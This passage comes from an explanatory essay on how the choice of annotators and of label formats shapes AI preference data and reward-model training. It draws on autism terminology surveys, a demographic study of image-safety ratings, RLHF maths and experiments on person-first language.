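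Age at diagnosis seems to matter too. Bosman and Thijs calculated the share of each person's life that had passed before diagnosis, which averaged almost 80%. People diagnosed relatively late saw fewer benefits in person-first language, and this went with a better opinion of identity-first language. But *From diagnosis to dialogue* reports that older Dutch adults who had learned late in life that they were autistic preferred person-first language. A late diagnosis may shift people's preferences without outweighing the influence of their language or country.

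These differences matter because many surveys don't reach a fair cross-section of autistic people. In *Representativeness of autistic samples in studies recruiting through social media*, Rødgaard, Jensen and colleagues examined 36 studies on various topics. The typical sample had 1.6 women for every man, although about three times as many men as women have an autism diagnosis. In a typical study, the average age at diagnosis was nearly 30, and about 60% of participants had a college or university degree. Rødgaard and colleagues stress that a large sample doesn't correct for bias. They cite the 1936 *Literary Digest* poll, which collected over two million replies but predicted the wrong winner of the US presidential election.

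An imbalance in the annotator pool affects some questions more than others. In Buijsman and colleagues' survey, gender made no significant difference to the choice of term once the team had accounted for age, education and other traits. A surplus of women might therefore do little harm to a survey about names, while a surplus of people with a late diagnosis or a strong autism identity could distort it considerably. A developer who balanced the pool only by gender would leave the more important imbalance in place.

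The Dutch register is also unrepresentative. About 71% of the adults reported an IQ above 115, a level that about 16% of the general population reaches. About 65% of this high-IQ group favoured person-first language, compared with about 80% of those who reported an IQ between 86 and 115, so a more typical sample might have favoured it more strongly.

It is harder to guess what autistic people with intellectual disabilities would say. The surveys have conflicting results for other autistic people, but they contain very little data on this group. Rødgaard and colleagues cite an estimate that about a quarter of autistic people under 28 have an intellectual disability, but fewer than 1% of the adults in the Dutch survey reported an IQ of 70 or below. Schuck and colleagues note that all 19 studies in their review took place online and probably included few people with intellectual disabilities.

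The surveys also differ in whom they count as autistic. Everybody in the Dutch register survey reported a formal diagnosis, while 128 of Keating and colleagues' 654 participants had identified themselves as autistic. *New study finds online self-reports may not accurately reflect clinical autism diagnoses* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which adults who reported many autistic traits online differed from diagnosed adults in their social behaviour and mental health symptoms. A developer can't assume that diagnosed and self-identified people would give the same answers. This doesn't show that self-identified people should be excluded, since a diagnosis can be hard to get.

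### Parents and professionals

Developers may be tempted to recruit annotators who know the group well, because they are easier to find. Asking parents would have changed little about the choice between person-first and identity-first language, since parents in both the Netherlands and the US preferred the same wording as their country's autistic adults. Among 286 Dutch parents, 82.5% chose person-first language. Disability Scoop's *‘Autistic’ Or ‘Person With Autism’?* (2022) reports that most of the 81 parents in the US survey liked identity-first language best.

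Including professionals is more likely to change the answer. The 207 in the US survey were more likely to prefer person-first terms, as were the 44 relatives and friends. The 97 people with no connection to autism split about evenly. Even if every professional had chosen person-first language, identity-first language would still have won 51% of the votes in a pool of the professionals and the autistic adults. But if the pool had contained equal numbers of each, identity-first language would have needed support from more than 13% of the professionals to win.

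Taboas and colleagues point out that the professionals' preference matches the guidelines for their work. Their labels may therefore partly reflect what the guidelines require them to write. A developer who counted each professional as an independent judge would in effect give the guidelines' writers many votes.

The words that researchers use also vary with how much control autistic people have over the research. *A comprehensive mapping review of participatory autism research over a 22-year period* covers studies that involved the autism community to different degrees. Where researchers only informed community members, 84% of studies used person-first language. Identity-first language appeared in 80% of co-produced studies and in every study under community control. This may show what autistic people choose when they have the power to, but it could also partly reflect who takes part, since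 those who help run research may identify more strongly with the autism community than those who don't.

One pool's answer can influence how people write for a long time. *Discursive constructions of autism on social media* notes that journals drew on a UK survey of autistic respondents when they wrote their policies on language. Authors who follow those policies produce more text with the same wording, and developers may train chatbots on it.

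### How much does a demographic label reveal?

The usual remedy for a skewed pool of annotators is to recruit fixed numbers of people by age, gender and ethnicity. *Whose View of Safety?* tests how well these categories predict people's judgements of AI-generated images. The Google team behind it recruited 637 people in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. They judged how harmful 1,000 images were, given the prompts that produced them. Each person judged about 50 images, and people from 20 to 30 of the groups judged each image.

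Overall inter-rater reliability was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But the team had deliberately favoured images that had divided an earlier panel of trained raters, so people would presumably agree more about ordinary images.

To find out whether members of a group judge images similarly, the team calculated a group association index, which is the agreement among the group's members divided by their agreement with everyone else. An index of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with each other, so knowing that someone belongs to the group does little to predict how they will judge an image. A higher index means that members share a view to some extent.

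| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| Black people, all ages | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Black people aged 18–27 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 |
| Black people aged 28–43 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.29 |
| White people aged 18–27 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.19 |
| Latino people aged 44 and over | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.83 |

Most indices were close to 1. After the team corrected for the number of groups it tested, only Black raters as a whole and the two younger groups of Black raters had an index significantly above 1. The index for all raters aged 18–27 was 1.04, so a quota for young people would have missed the shared view among young Black people. The older Latino raters agreed with outsiders slightly more than with one another, though this could be due to chance.

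Young Black annotators didn't share a single viewpoint, even with an index of 1.38. Agreement among them was only 0.33, so one of them can't stand in for the rest. Differences between group averages are also a poor guide to individual scores. A Black rater's score for personal harm would be higher than a White rater's about 57% of the time. The figure was 55% for women and men, and 50.3% for the youngest and oldest raters, which is close to chance.

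Small differences between individuals can still change a pool's verdict. The team simulated safety checks by drawing five people from one group and five from everybody else, averaging each set's scores, and repeating this 100 times. For South Asian, Latino and Black raters, each group would probably have flagged 24 to 28 images that the other raters would have passed, or about 6% of the 450 images chosen for possible bias. In this dataset, then, the choice of annotators changed a noticeable minority of verdicts, even for groups whose index was close to 1.

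Instead of recruiting annotators, a developer might ask an AI model to answer as a member of each group. The team tried this with a small version of Google's Gemma. When the prompt gave no demographic details, the model's scores were almost unrelated to people's, with a correlation of 0.02. When it named an age band, gender and ethnicity, the correlation rose to 0.23. However, the published prompts with demographic details also define 0 as safe and 4 as very unsafe, while the one without them doesn't define either end of the scale. The improvement may have come largely from that definition rather than the demographic details. A current model would probably do better with either kind of prompt.

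The dataset has little direct evidence about disability, because the team did not recruit by disability and only ten of the 1,000 prompts contained a word connected with it. But the team's method would be useful with disabled annotators. Blind annotators as a group would probably have a high index on whether somebody is holding a cane properly, but perhaps an index close to 1 on whether a picture should show the cane at all.

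A low index wouldn't prove that the disagreement is random, because a group may contain two camps whose members largely agree among themselves. Autistic adults with stronger and weaker ties to the autism community may be an example. In that case, the developer might learn more by grouping annotators by their attitudes. The Google team suggests that future work could test whether people's values predict their ratings.

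### What a dataset should publish

If the developer in the opening example published only the 63%, nobody else could tell that the result depended on the mix of annotators. Publishing the 70% and the 35% as well would let anyone work out the result for a different pool and see that it flips at 43%. So a dataset should include the number of annotators in each subgroup, how each subgroup voted, and the agreement within and between subgroups.

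Users of the dataset also need to know how its participants were recruited. The Dutch surveys are easy to assess because the researchers state where they recruited, who counted as autistic and what they asked. Many of the studies that Rødgaard and colleagues examined reported very little about their participants. In *Whose View of Safety?*, the earlier panel of trained raters labelled images quite differently from the 637 recruits, particularly images involving bias. But nobody had recorded the panel's demographics, so the team couldn't tell whether training or background explained the difference. Developers should describe their professional annotators as carefully as their volunteers.

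A description of the sample should also include the people who dropped out. Of the 313 people who opened Bosman and Thijs's survey, 42 left just after the questions about their connection to the autism community and before the questions about language. If they felt less connected than the people who stayed, the final sample would overstate support for identity-first language.

Publishing all this could reveal who individual annotators are, for example if a table shows how two deafblind annotators from one city voted. Some people would be unwilling to disclose a disability if the published table could identify them. A developer can merge very small groups before publication, but then outsiders can't check whether those groups lost every vote.

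### What balanced recruitment can't fix

A pool of annotators can match the population on every published category and still be unrepresentative in other ways. Suppose half of autistic adults identify strongly with the autism community, and that 80% of these and 40% of the others prefer identity-first language. The true figure is 60%. If strong identifiers are three times as likely to answer the survey, they will make up three-quarters of the pool, and the survey result will be 70%. Balancing the pool by gender won't correct this if strong identifiers are equally common among men and women.

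The pool for *Whose View of Safety?* was balanced in this sense, but everyone in it lived in the United States or Britain, spoke fluent English and had at least a technical or community college education. They had also all agreed to take part in studies with harmful content, which is an ethical precaution but excludes people who avoid such images because they find them upsetting. Some categories were also broad, such as "East Asian", which included people from the Middle East.

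Giving extra weight to under-represented people can help only if the pool contains some of them. If a pool of a thousand includes three autistic people with intellectual disabilities, the developer can multiply their votes, but the result will depend heavily on which three took part. Reaching people in this group may require interviews, pictures or a trusted supporter instead of an online form, and a supporter might influence their answers.

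A developer who wants a "balanced" pool also has to decide, before recruiting anybody, whether to give each subgroup or each person an equal say. If wheelchair users and people with invisible disabilities each made up half the pool in the opening example, 52.5% of the votes would favour the device. If the pool instead matched the population, and wheelchair users were less than 43% of the two groups combined, the device would lose.

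## What is lost when disagreement becomes an either/or label

Most annotators, however carefully chosen, will be asked only which of two pictures is better. Someone who slightly prefers picture A gives the same answer as someone who finds picture B humiliating. The developer then turns the answers into scores and tunes an image generator on those scores, and information can be lost at each stage.

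### How 60% of the votes becomes 98% of the pictures

Suppose 60 of 100 disabled annotators prefer picture A, which shows no assistive device, to picture B, which shows a wheelchair. Most reward models learn from votes like these through the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each picture a reward and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on *g*, which is A's reward minus B's:

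P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*g*))

This is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. A 60/40 split implies a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A reward model that has learned the votes perfectly therefore scores A about 0.41 higher than B, and anyone can recover the 60% from that gap.

The trouble starts when the developer tunes the generator. If a high score were the only aim, the generator would draw A every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that even a 51/49 split would have this result. This is an extreme form of preference collapse, a term they coined. Developers usually limit the effect by subtracting a penalty for departing from the original model, so that the generator maximises:

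average reward − β × (divergence from the original model)

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets its weight. In the best mix of pictures, the tuned model's odds of drawing A rather than B are the original odds multiplied by exp(*g*/β), which in this example is 1.5 to the power of 1/β.

If the original model drew A and B equally often, a β of 1 gives odds of 1.5 to 1, so A makes up 60% of the pictures. With the same votes and the same reward model, a β of 0.1 gives odds of about 58 to 1, so A makes up 98%.

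The match at β = 1 also depends on the original model starting from an even split. Tevissen's early audit found models that drew a wheelchair at least 94% of the time, so a more realistic original model might draw A in only 5% of its pictures.

| β | Share of A if the original model drew it 50% of the time | Share of A if the original model drew it 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 11% |
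| 0.1 | 98% | 75% |

A strong penalty keeps the old default dominant even when the majority votes against it, while a weak one gives the majority far more than its share. A β of about 0.12 would raise A's share from 5% to 60%, but a prompt with a different starting mix would need a different β. Xiao and colleagues argue that the original model's bias carries over in this way even if the reward model is perfect. They propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for variety, which in theory makes A's share 60% from any starting point. When they tried a version of this on two language models, the mismatch between the models' outputs and the reward model's preferences fell by only 29% and 41%.

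Taking a majority vote before training discards more information. If the developer collects 100 votes on the pair but stores only the winner, A always beats B in the training data. No finite gap between their scores gives A a 100% chance of winning, so training keeps widening the gap until something else stops it. A 60/40 split and a 95/5 split produce the same training data, so changing β cannot recover the difference.

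*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, by Xu, Santosh and Plank, cites research on two public preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples. Error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. Yet the major public datasets either have one annotator per example or reduce several annotators' answers to one.

A reward model can still learn how a group is split when each example has only one annotator. If a hundred similar pairs each go to a different, randomly chosen person, about 60 of the labels will favour the picture without a device, and the model can learn a gap of 0.41 from them. But nobody can then check whether the other 40 people disagreed or just clicked the wrong button.

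### How much people care

Suppose that each of the 60 people who prefer A gains 1 unit of benefit from seeing it instead of B, while each of the other 40 loses 5. A wins the vote, but it leaves the group worse off by an average of 1.4 units per person (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4).

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a company that trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. The company trains the chatbot on customers' votes, so it mentions the grant less. Most students get slightly better answers, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

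The reward model can't correct for this because its inputs don't identify who cast each vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the model's inputs. For pictures of disabled people, it could include the annotator's disability, where they live, or whether they imagined the picture on a poster or in a medical textbook.

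The problem arises even when only one person's preferences matter. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) consider a developer with one set of preferences and many prompts. With either/or labels, correcting a dangerous medical error in one answer and improving the spelling in another each count as a single win. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method using only either/or comparisons can always find the model the developer would like best.

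The votes still carry some information about how strongly people feel, because people who barely care choose less consistently. Suppose each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own gain or loss as the gap. People who gain 1 from A will choose it only 73% of the time, while those who lose 5 will choose B more than 99% of the time. A then gets about 44% of the votes and rightly loses.

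But this correction has a limit, since nobody can choose B more than 100% of the time. If 75% of people gain 1 from A and 25% lose 5, A still does harm on average (−0.5), but it wins with 55% of the votes.

### The other pictures affect the winner

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that when a group is divided, an ordinary reward model ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule in which each option's score is its average share of the vote against every other option. This can produce a winner that most people didn't want.

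Suppose a dataset contains a close-up of a wheelchair user, a picture with the wheelchair in the background, and a picture with no wheelchair. Of the annotators, 60% rank the pictures in that order. The other 40% like the background picture best and the close-up least. The close-up gets 60% of the vote against each of the others, so its Borda count, the average of its vote shares, is 60%. The background picture gets 40% against the close-up and 100% against the picture with no wheelchair, so its count is 70%. The reward model therefore scores the background picture highest, although most annotators prefer the close-up to either alternative.

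That may well be a good result, since nobody ranks the background picture last. But it depends on which pictures the dataset happens to include. If it had contained only the first two, the close-up would have won, and developers rarely consider this when choosing pictures.

The rule also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer no wheelchair to one in the background, the background picture's count would fall from 70% to 40%, and their favourite would win.

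Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that either/or labels rank options by average benefit if people's opinions vary around the average independently and in the same way for every option. This might be roughly true of ten similar portraits that differ in lighting. It is unlikely to be true if people are indifferent to nine pictures but split into two camps over the tenth, as they may if it shows a wheelchair prominently.

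A developer can recover some of the hidden disagreement without collecting new labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each output instead of a single score. An output that some people love and others hate should get a wide range. They tested the method on chatbot answers in which half the labels rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness, and the training data didn't identify which was which.

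An ordinary reward model gave the harmful answer a higher score for 25% of prompts designed to trick chatbots. When researchers judged each answer by a score near the bottom of its predicted range, the figure fell to 13% in their best version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. A developer who did the same with pictures would give the most weight to the people who dislike them most, which could protect a minority or give it a veto.

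### How much benefit can votes miss?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, quantify the possible loss. A training method's distortion is, in the worst case, the highest average benefit any system could give people divided by the average benefit they get from the system the method produces. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means people might get only half the benefit they could have had.

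Each person's benefit from a picture ranges from 0 to 1, and a number, here called *s*, describes how reliably people choose the picture they prefer. When *s* is 5, someone who values one picture at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99% of the time, but someone who values them at 0.1 and 0 chooses the first only 62% of the time.

A small example, modelled on their proof, shows how the loss arises. Ten pictures answer the same prompt. One-fifth of the annotators value one picture at 1, because it is the only one that shows anyone like them, and the other nine at 0. The remaining four-fifths value that picture at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. When the annotators vote between that picture and any other, it gets 99% of the first group's votes and 38% of the second group's, or 50% overall. Votes between any two of the other nine also split evenly, because nobody prefers either.

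So every pair is tied, and the developer couldn't identify the best picture even with a million more votes. That picture gives people an average benefit of 0.2, while each of the others gives 0.08, so a developer who picks one at random will probably miss more than half of the possible benefit.

Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (*s*/2) × (1 + exp(−*s*)) / (1 − exp(−*s*)), which is about 2.5 for an *s* of 5. When people choose very reliably, the worst-case distortion of ordinary reward-model training is at least about twice the unavoidable minimum, even without a penalty for departing from the original model. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with *s*. The reward model fits the pairs that annotators saw most often, and it can be badly wrong about the pair the generator has to choose between.

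An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum. It looks for a mix of outputs that no other permitted mix would beat on average in head-to-head votes.

These are worst cases, and real losses may be much smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one either/or choice per person. Under Nash learning, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28. It fell to 1.08 under their own method, which let the system serve different groups differently. This is encouraging for an image generator that has some information about its user, but it doesn't help with a poster that everyone sees. People may also be less divided about coffee than about how to depict disability.

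### Half the answers were neutral

A project in Montreal shows how much information can be lost even when researchers collect it with great care. In *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied pictures of public spaces such as parks and streets, working for two years with 30 community organisations, including disability groups. Workshop participants came up with 634 concepts that mattered to them, which they and the team merged into 35 criteria and then into six: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

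Eighteen annotators then compared pairs of pictures. For each pair, they saw three of the six criteria and moved a slider for each one, from −1 (strongly prefer the left picture) to +1 (strongly prefer the right), with the middle meaning neither. After cleaning the data, the team had 35,510 annotations and used them to tune Stable Diffusion XL with direct preference optimisation.

That method needs a winner and a loser, so the team reduced the sliders to either/or labels, which treated a slight preference the same as a strong one. If an annotator preferred the left picture for safety and comfort but the right one for accessibility, the left picture won by two criteria to one, and the label left out the objection about accessibility. This was a majority vote within one person's judgement, so it would have happened even if all 18 people had agreed. The team didn't use the neutral answers.

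In the final test, annotators preferred the tuned model's picture about 700 times and the original model's about 300 times, and were neutral about 1,100 times. (The paper gives the total as 2,200, but *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) gives 2,100, which matches the sum.) If a developer dropped the neutral answers, they could report that people chose the tuned model 70% of the time. Counting each neutral answer as half a vote for each side would give about 60%, the same result as if nobody were neutral and two firm camps split 60/40.

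Neutral answers are hard to interpret because the annotator might have seen no difference, found each picture better in some way, or not known how to judge inclusivity from a picture of a street. They were more common for inclusivity and diversity than for comfort. The instructions had warned annotators that the middle of the slider would "provide no distinct preference data", which may have discouraged some people from using it. Mushkani argues that a city should treat so many neutral answers as a reason for residents to discuss the question further, rather than leave the software to resolve it.

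An either/or label also omits the reason for the choice. When the team asked for a shopping mall with wide aisles, ramps and accessible restrooms, a version of the model tuned only on accessibility judgements added more stairs. Mushkani and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the model's limited ability to draw specialised details. That is plausible, but the labels can't have helped much, because they recorded which picture was more accessible without recording that a ramp was the reason.

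### When both pictures are bad

The community leads in Microsoft's project had trouble with either/or labels for a different reason. *Measuring Preferred Representation* reports that early versions of the task sometimes paired two equally poor pictures, one that made a disabled person look like a child and one that left out the disability. The leads couldn't consistently say which was worse.

If the researchers had insisted on an answer, one of these pictures would have entered the dataset as a winner, and tuning would have pushed the generator towards it. The Bradley–Terry model cannot record that both pictures are bad, because its predictions depend only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 10 to every picture's reward would change none of those predictions, so the scores have no natural pass mark. A lead can supply an absolute standard by rating both pictures 1 out of 5.

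A single picture could also be good in one respect and bad in another, for example when a market scene looked convincingly local but the assistive device was badly drawn. The researchers used one overall rating with an optional comment instead of separate ratings for each aspect. The leads had found it hard to judge representation separately when the image quality was poor, and the researchers worried that defining the categories would mean deciding what mattered in a picture. They say they chose a five-point scale to keep the workload manageable, not because tests had shown it to be best.

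This solved the problem of two bad pictures, but the score doesn't record what is wrong with each one. The picture with the childlike figure and the one with the missing disability both get a 1, and a Community Scorer learns to predict only that number. A designer who wants to fix a picture needs to know which fault it has.

### Why developers still use either/or labels

Either/or labels are quick to give. The Montreal annotators could do about 90 comparisons in 25 minutes, even with up to three sliders for each pair. When the team tried asking about all six criteria, people found the task difficult and felt they were making less progress. A developer with a fixed budget may learn more from many simple answers than from a few detailed ones, especially if the simple answers come from a wider range of people.

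Either/or labels also avoid the problem that people use rating scales differently, because annotators only say which picture is better. Whitfill and Slocum say that researchers have avoided asking people how strong their preferences are because the answers are noisy, poorly calibrated and take mental effort to give. Labels that record strength also reward exaggeration, although the Borda example shows that either/or labels can be manipulated too.

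An either/or label is enough for plain errors, such as a white cane shown in someone's armpit. Richer labels are most justified when people disagree about emphasis or identity, so a developer could use them only for those pictures.

### What better labels would record

The smallest change is to let annotators say that two pictures are equally good, but the standard Bradley–Terry model gives ties zero probability. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), developers of chatbot rankings have handled this by counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) similarly gives "same as" a value of 0.5. With this scoring, a hundred people who think two pictures are equally good produce the same total as fifty who prefer one picture and fifty who prefer the other.

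Two older extensions of the model, by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson, treat a tie as a separate outcome. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts both for tuning. In each, a tie is most likely when the two rewards are close. There is little evidence from real annotators. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) had no human-labelled ties because collecting them is expensive and slow. A tie also doesn't show whether both pictures are good or both are bad, so a developer would do better to offer those as separate answers.

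In a graded comparison, people say whether one picture is slightly, moderately or significantly better than another. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers have mostly handled such answers by making ad hoc changes to a model designed for either/or choices. For example, the developers of the language model Llama 2 tried requiring a score gap that was larger by a hand-picked number: 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". The paper's models instead learn from the data how large a gap each phrase represents. They predicted the strength of people's preferences to within one level about 85% of the time. This is a fairly lenient test, but it suggests that people use the phrases consistently enough for a model to learn from them.

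*ResponseRank* (2025) infers the strength of annotators' preferences from data about how they responded, without asking them anything extra. This would let developers reuse old datasets, but annotators could be slow or hesitant for reasons other than a weak preference, particularly if they use assistive technology.

Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with another, for over 25,000 pairs. The annotators reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than an either/or choice. The extra effort seems modest, since someone who could do 750 comparisons in four hours would still manage about 680 to 710. Models trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than models trained on either/or labels, so the amounts contained real information.

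Measuring preferences in money is a problem when a group is divided, because a richer annotator can offer more for the same improvement. Whitfill and Slocum adjust for this by dividing each person's amounts by how widely that person's amounts vary. But if one annotator cares five times as much as another about every picture, the adjustment makes the two look identical. The adjusted amounts can show which pictures matter most to each person, but not which people have the most at stake, which is what the case of the 40 people who each lose 5 depends on.

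Only written reasons would distinguish an objection to the childlike figure from an objection to the missing disability. They could also show that a neutral annotator liked both pictures for different reasons. But they take longer to write, and someone has to read them. An AI model could sort them, but it might misclassify an objection that only people with that disability would make.

Publishing only an average or a winner loses the split among annotators, whatever the label format. Xu, Santosh and Plank praise the makers of HelpSteer2, a dataset of chatbot answers, for releasing individual annotators' ratings after first publishing only the averages. Linking all the labels from each annotator would help even more. In the example with ten pictures, every pair is tied, but a fifth of the annotators would choose the same picture nearly every time they saw it. Gölz and colleagues note that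 a method that used such patterns could in principle find that picture, though the usual methods don't.

The table shows what a developer could learn from each format, assuming in every row except the first that the dataset includes every annotator's answer.

| Label format | How the group split | How much people care | Whether both pictures are bad | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's choice only | No | No | No | No |
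| Each person's either/or choice | Yes | Indirectly | No | No |
| Either/or choice with a tie option | Yes | A little | No | No |
| Graded comparison | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Rating of each picture from 1 to 5 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Either/or choice with a written reason | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |

Combining formats would fill most of the gaps. For instance, annotators could rate each picture from 1 to 5 and explain only their lowest ratings, which would take less time than explaining every rating.

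More detailed labels change the pictures only if the training method can use them. The Montreal team had sliders, separate criteria and neutral answers, but discarded all of this detail because its tuning method could use only labels that marked one picture as the winner and another as the loser. Pairwise calibrated rewards can use the share of people who preferred each picture, but not how much they cared or why.

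## Whether evidence about viewers could settle the matter

Written reasons would show that people who reject the same picture can be making different kinds of claim. Suppose two disabled annotators dislike a picture of a wheelchair racer breaking the finishing tape. One thinks it will make employers expect every disabled employee to be heroic. The other says, "That's not who I am." Researchers could test the claim about employers by showing the picture to some employers and not others, then comparing their attitudes, but that experiment couldn't determine whether the picture reflects who the second annotator is.

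Many arguments about depiction are predictions. Some supporters of person-first language predict that it will stop people from seeing only the label, while some critics predict that it will single disabled people out. City members of the Kenyan vision-impairment organisation were also making a prediction when they worried that rural pictures would reinforce stereotypes. But an autistic person who says that autism is part of who they are isn't predicting anything. One way to tell whether an argument depends on a prediction is to ask the person making it whether they would change their mind if an experiment went against them.

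Some objections contain both kinds of claim. According to the disability organisation RespectAbility (2023), the comedian Stella Young used the term "inspiration porn" for images that present disabled people as inspiring just because they are disabled. Young said that such images "objectify one group of people for the benefit of another group of people". RespectAbility adds that they damage society's perception of disabled people. Evidence that viewers respected disabled people more after seeing these images would count against RespectAbility's claim about perception, but not against Young's objection to using disabled people for others' benefit.

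### Does word order change what people think?

Spilfogel, Teunissen and Kamenetsky (2026), in *Person-First or Identity-First*, tested whether word order affects how important a trait seems to a person's identity. They showed 238 people aged 18 to 30 short sentences such as "A blind person buys a sweater" or "A person who is blind buys a sweater". Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how important being blind was to who the person is, and did the same for the other traits among the 34 tested. The word order was chosen at random each time. Disabilities averaged 2.36, and other identities, such as race and religion, averaged 1.76. Word order made no significant difference, and the sample was large enough to make an average effect of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation unlikely.

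This counts against the idea that putting the person first makes listeners define somebody less by a disability. The experiment asked only one question about each identity, so word order could still affect pity or discrimination. Participants still cared about wording. For general terms such as "disabled", 49% preferred person-first language and 30% identity-first, while for blind and deaf people 43% preferred identity-first and 26% person-first. Only 16% of the sample were disabled, so these figures are weak evidence of what disabled people want. Spilfogel and colleagues advise following the preferences of disability communities, which makes sense if the choice matters to them and has little effect on listeners.

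A British experiment produced a more surprising result. Schumann and Zohny ran it as a registered report, publishing their plan before collecting any data, which makes it harder for researchers to change their hypotheses to fit the data. The plan (2024) and the results (2025) are separate papers with the same title, *Does attitude importance moderate the effects of person-first language?*

The pair recruited 681 adults and analysed answers from 522. They excluded people who misremembered the wording they had seen, and those who said they had a physical disability or had committed a violent crime. Each participant answered questions about one group, referred to by one name, on a scale from 1 to 5.

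| Average score | Most people | The physically disabled | People with a physical disability | Violent criminals | People who have committed a violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive stereotypes | 3.13 | 3.79 | 3.49 | 2.63 | 2.58 |
| Negative stereotypes | 2.34 | 1.65 | 1.85 | 3.88 | 3.49 |
| Dehumanisation | 2.69 | 2.21 | 2.38 | 3.50 | 3.40 |
| Negative feelings | 1.91 | 1.19 | 1.18 | 4.25 | 3.86 |
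| Reluctance to have contact | 2.92 | 1.71 | 1.79 | 4.50 | 4.08 |

Schumann and Zohny found that person-first language improved attitudes to violent offenders on three of five measures. For disabled people, it improved attitudes on none of the measures and slightly reduced positive stereotypes. They also report that it slightly increased dehumanisation, but that result (p = 0.029) did not meet the 0.01 threshold they had planned for five outcomes.

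The researchers had expected person-first language to work less well where people's negative attitudes mattered more to them. Violent crime did matter more to participants than physical disability, yet it was for violent crime that the wording helped. But the researchers couldn't test the hypothesis properly because participants' attitudes to disability were positive.

Neither side of the dispute over names should make too much of this. Identity-first campaigners usually ask for "disabled people", but the study tested "the physically disabled", which leaves out the word "people". Exclusions for misremembering the phrase were also uneven: 36 of the 138 people who read "the physically disabled" remembered it as "people with a physical disability", while only eight of the 134 who read the second phrase made the opposite mistake. The results were largely the same when the researchers included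 nearly everyone.

The safest conclusion is that the effect depends on the group and on the alternative. Schumann and Zohny cite an earlier study of 12 pairs of terms in which person-first language improved impressions only when the alternative was "leper" or "psychotic".

### A picture can be popular and still do harm

Research on Native American sports mascots suggests that how much people like an image is a poor guide to how it affects them. *Of Warrior Chiefs and Indian Princesses* (Fryberg, Markus and colleagues, 2008) reports four experiments with Native American students. In one, 48 high-school students saw Chief Wahoo (the cartoon mascot of the Cleveland Indians baseball team), Disney's Pocahontas, or a list of social problems such as high suicide rates, and wrote the first words that came to mind. For Chief Wahoo, 80% of the words were positive.

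Another 71 students saw the same material or none, then rated their own self-esteem. Those who saw Chief Wahoo scored lower than those who saw nothing and those who read about suicide and alcoholism. In a third experiment, with 150 students, Chief Wahoo and Pocahontas lowered students' opinion of their communities. In the last experiment, 179 college students described what they expected to be like in a year. Those who had seen a mascot mentioned study and work less often than those who had seen either no picture or an advertisement for the American Indian College Fund.

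The positive words and the drop in self-esteem came from different students, so the experiments don't show that anyone both liked the mascot and was harmed by it. In the high-school experiment, only the students who saw a picture read that most people know very little about American Indians beyond such images. That message could be discouraging in itself. The college experiment replaced this text with two short questions and still found an effect.

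Fryberg and colleagues think that mascots do harm because Americans see so few other portrayals of Native people. If that is right, pictures of wheelchair users might be harmless among varied pictures of disabled people but limiting when they are the only kind a model generates. None of these experiments tested that.

*The psychosocial effects of Native American mascots* (Davis-Delano, Gone and Fryberg, 2020) found only one other experimental project on Native people. It involved 33 Native and 36 non-Native students at the University of North Dakota, and the Native students felt worse even after seeing ordinary images of the university's mascot. Seven more projects tested non-Native viewers, and some found effects only in certain people. In one experiment with 81 undergraduates, a Native logo made liberal students associate Native Americans more strongly with words such as "savage" in a reaction-time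 test. Conservative students showed no such change, and the logo didn't affect what students openly said.

An article in City Journal, which a free-market think tank publishes, calls this research flimsy and dismisses the fall in self-esteem as half a point at most on a five-point scale. But half a point is a large fall, since it was also the standard deviation of the students' scores. City Journal's stronger objections are that the researchers measured self-esteem shortly after students saw the images, and that no study in the review measured grades or graduation.

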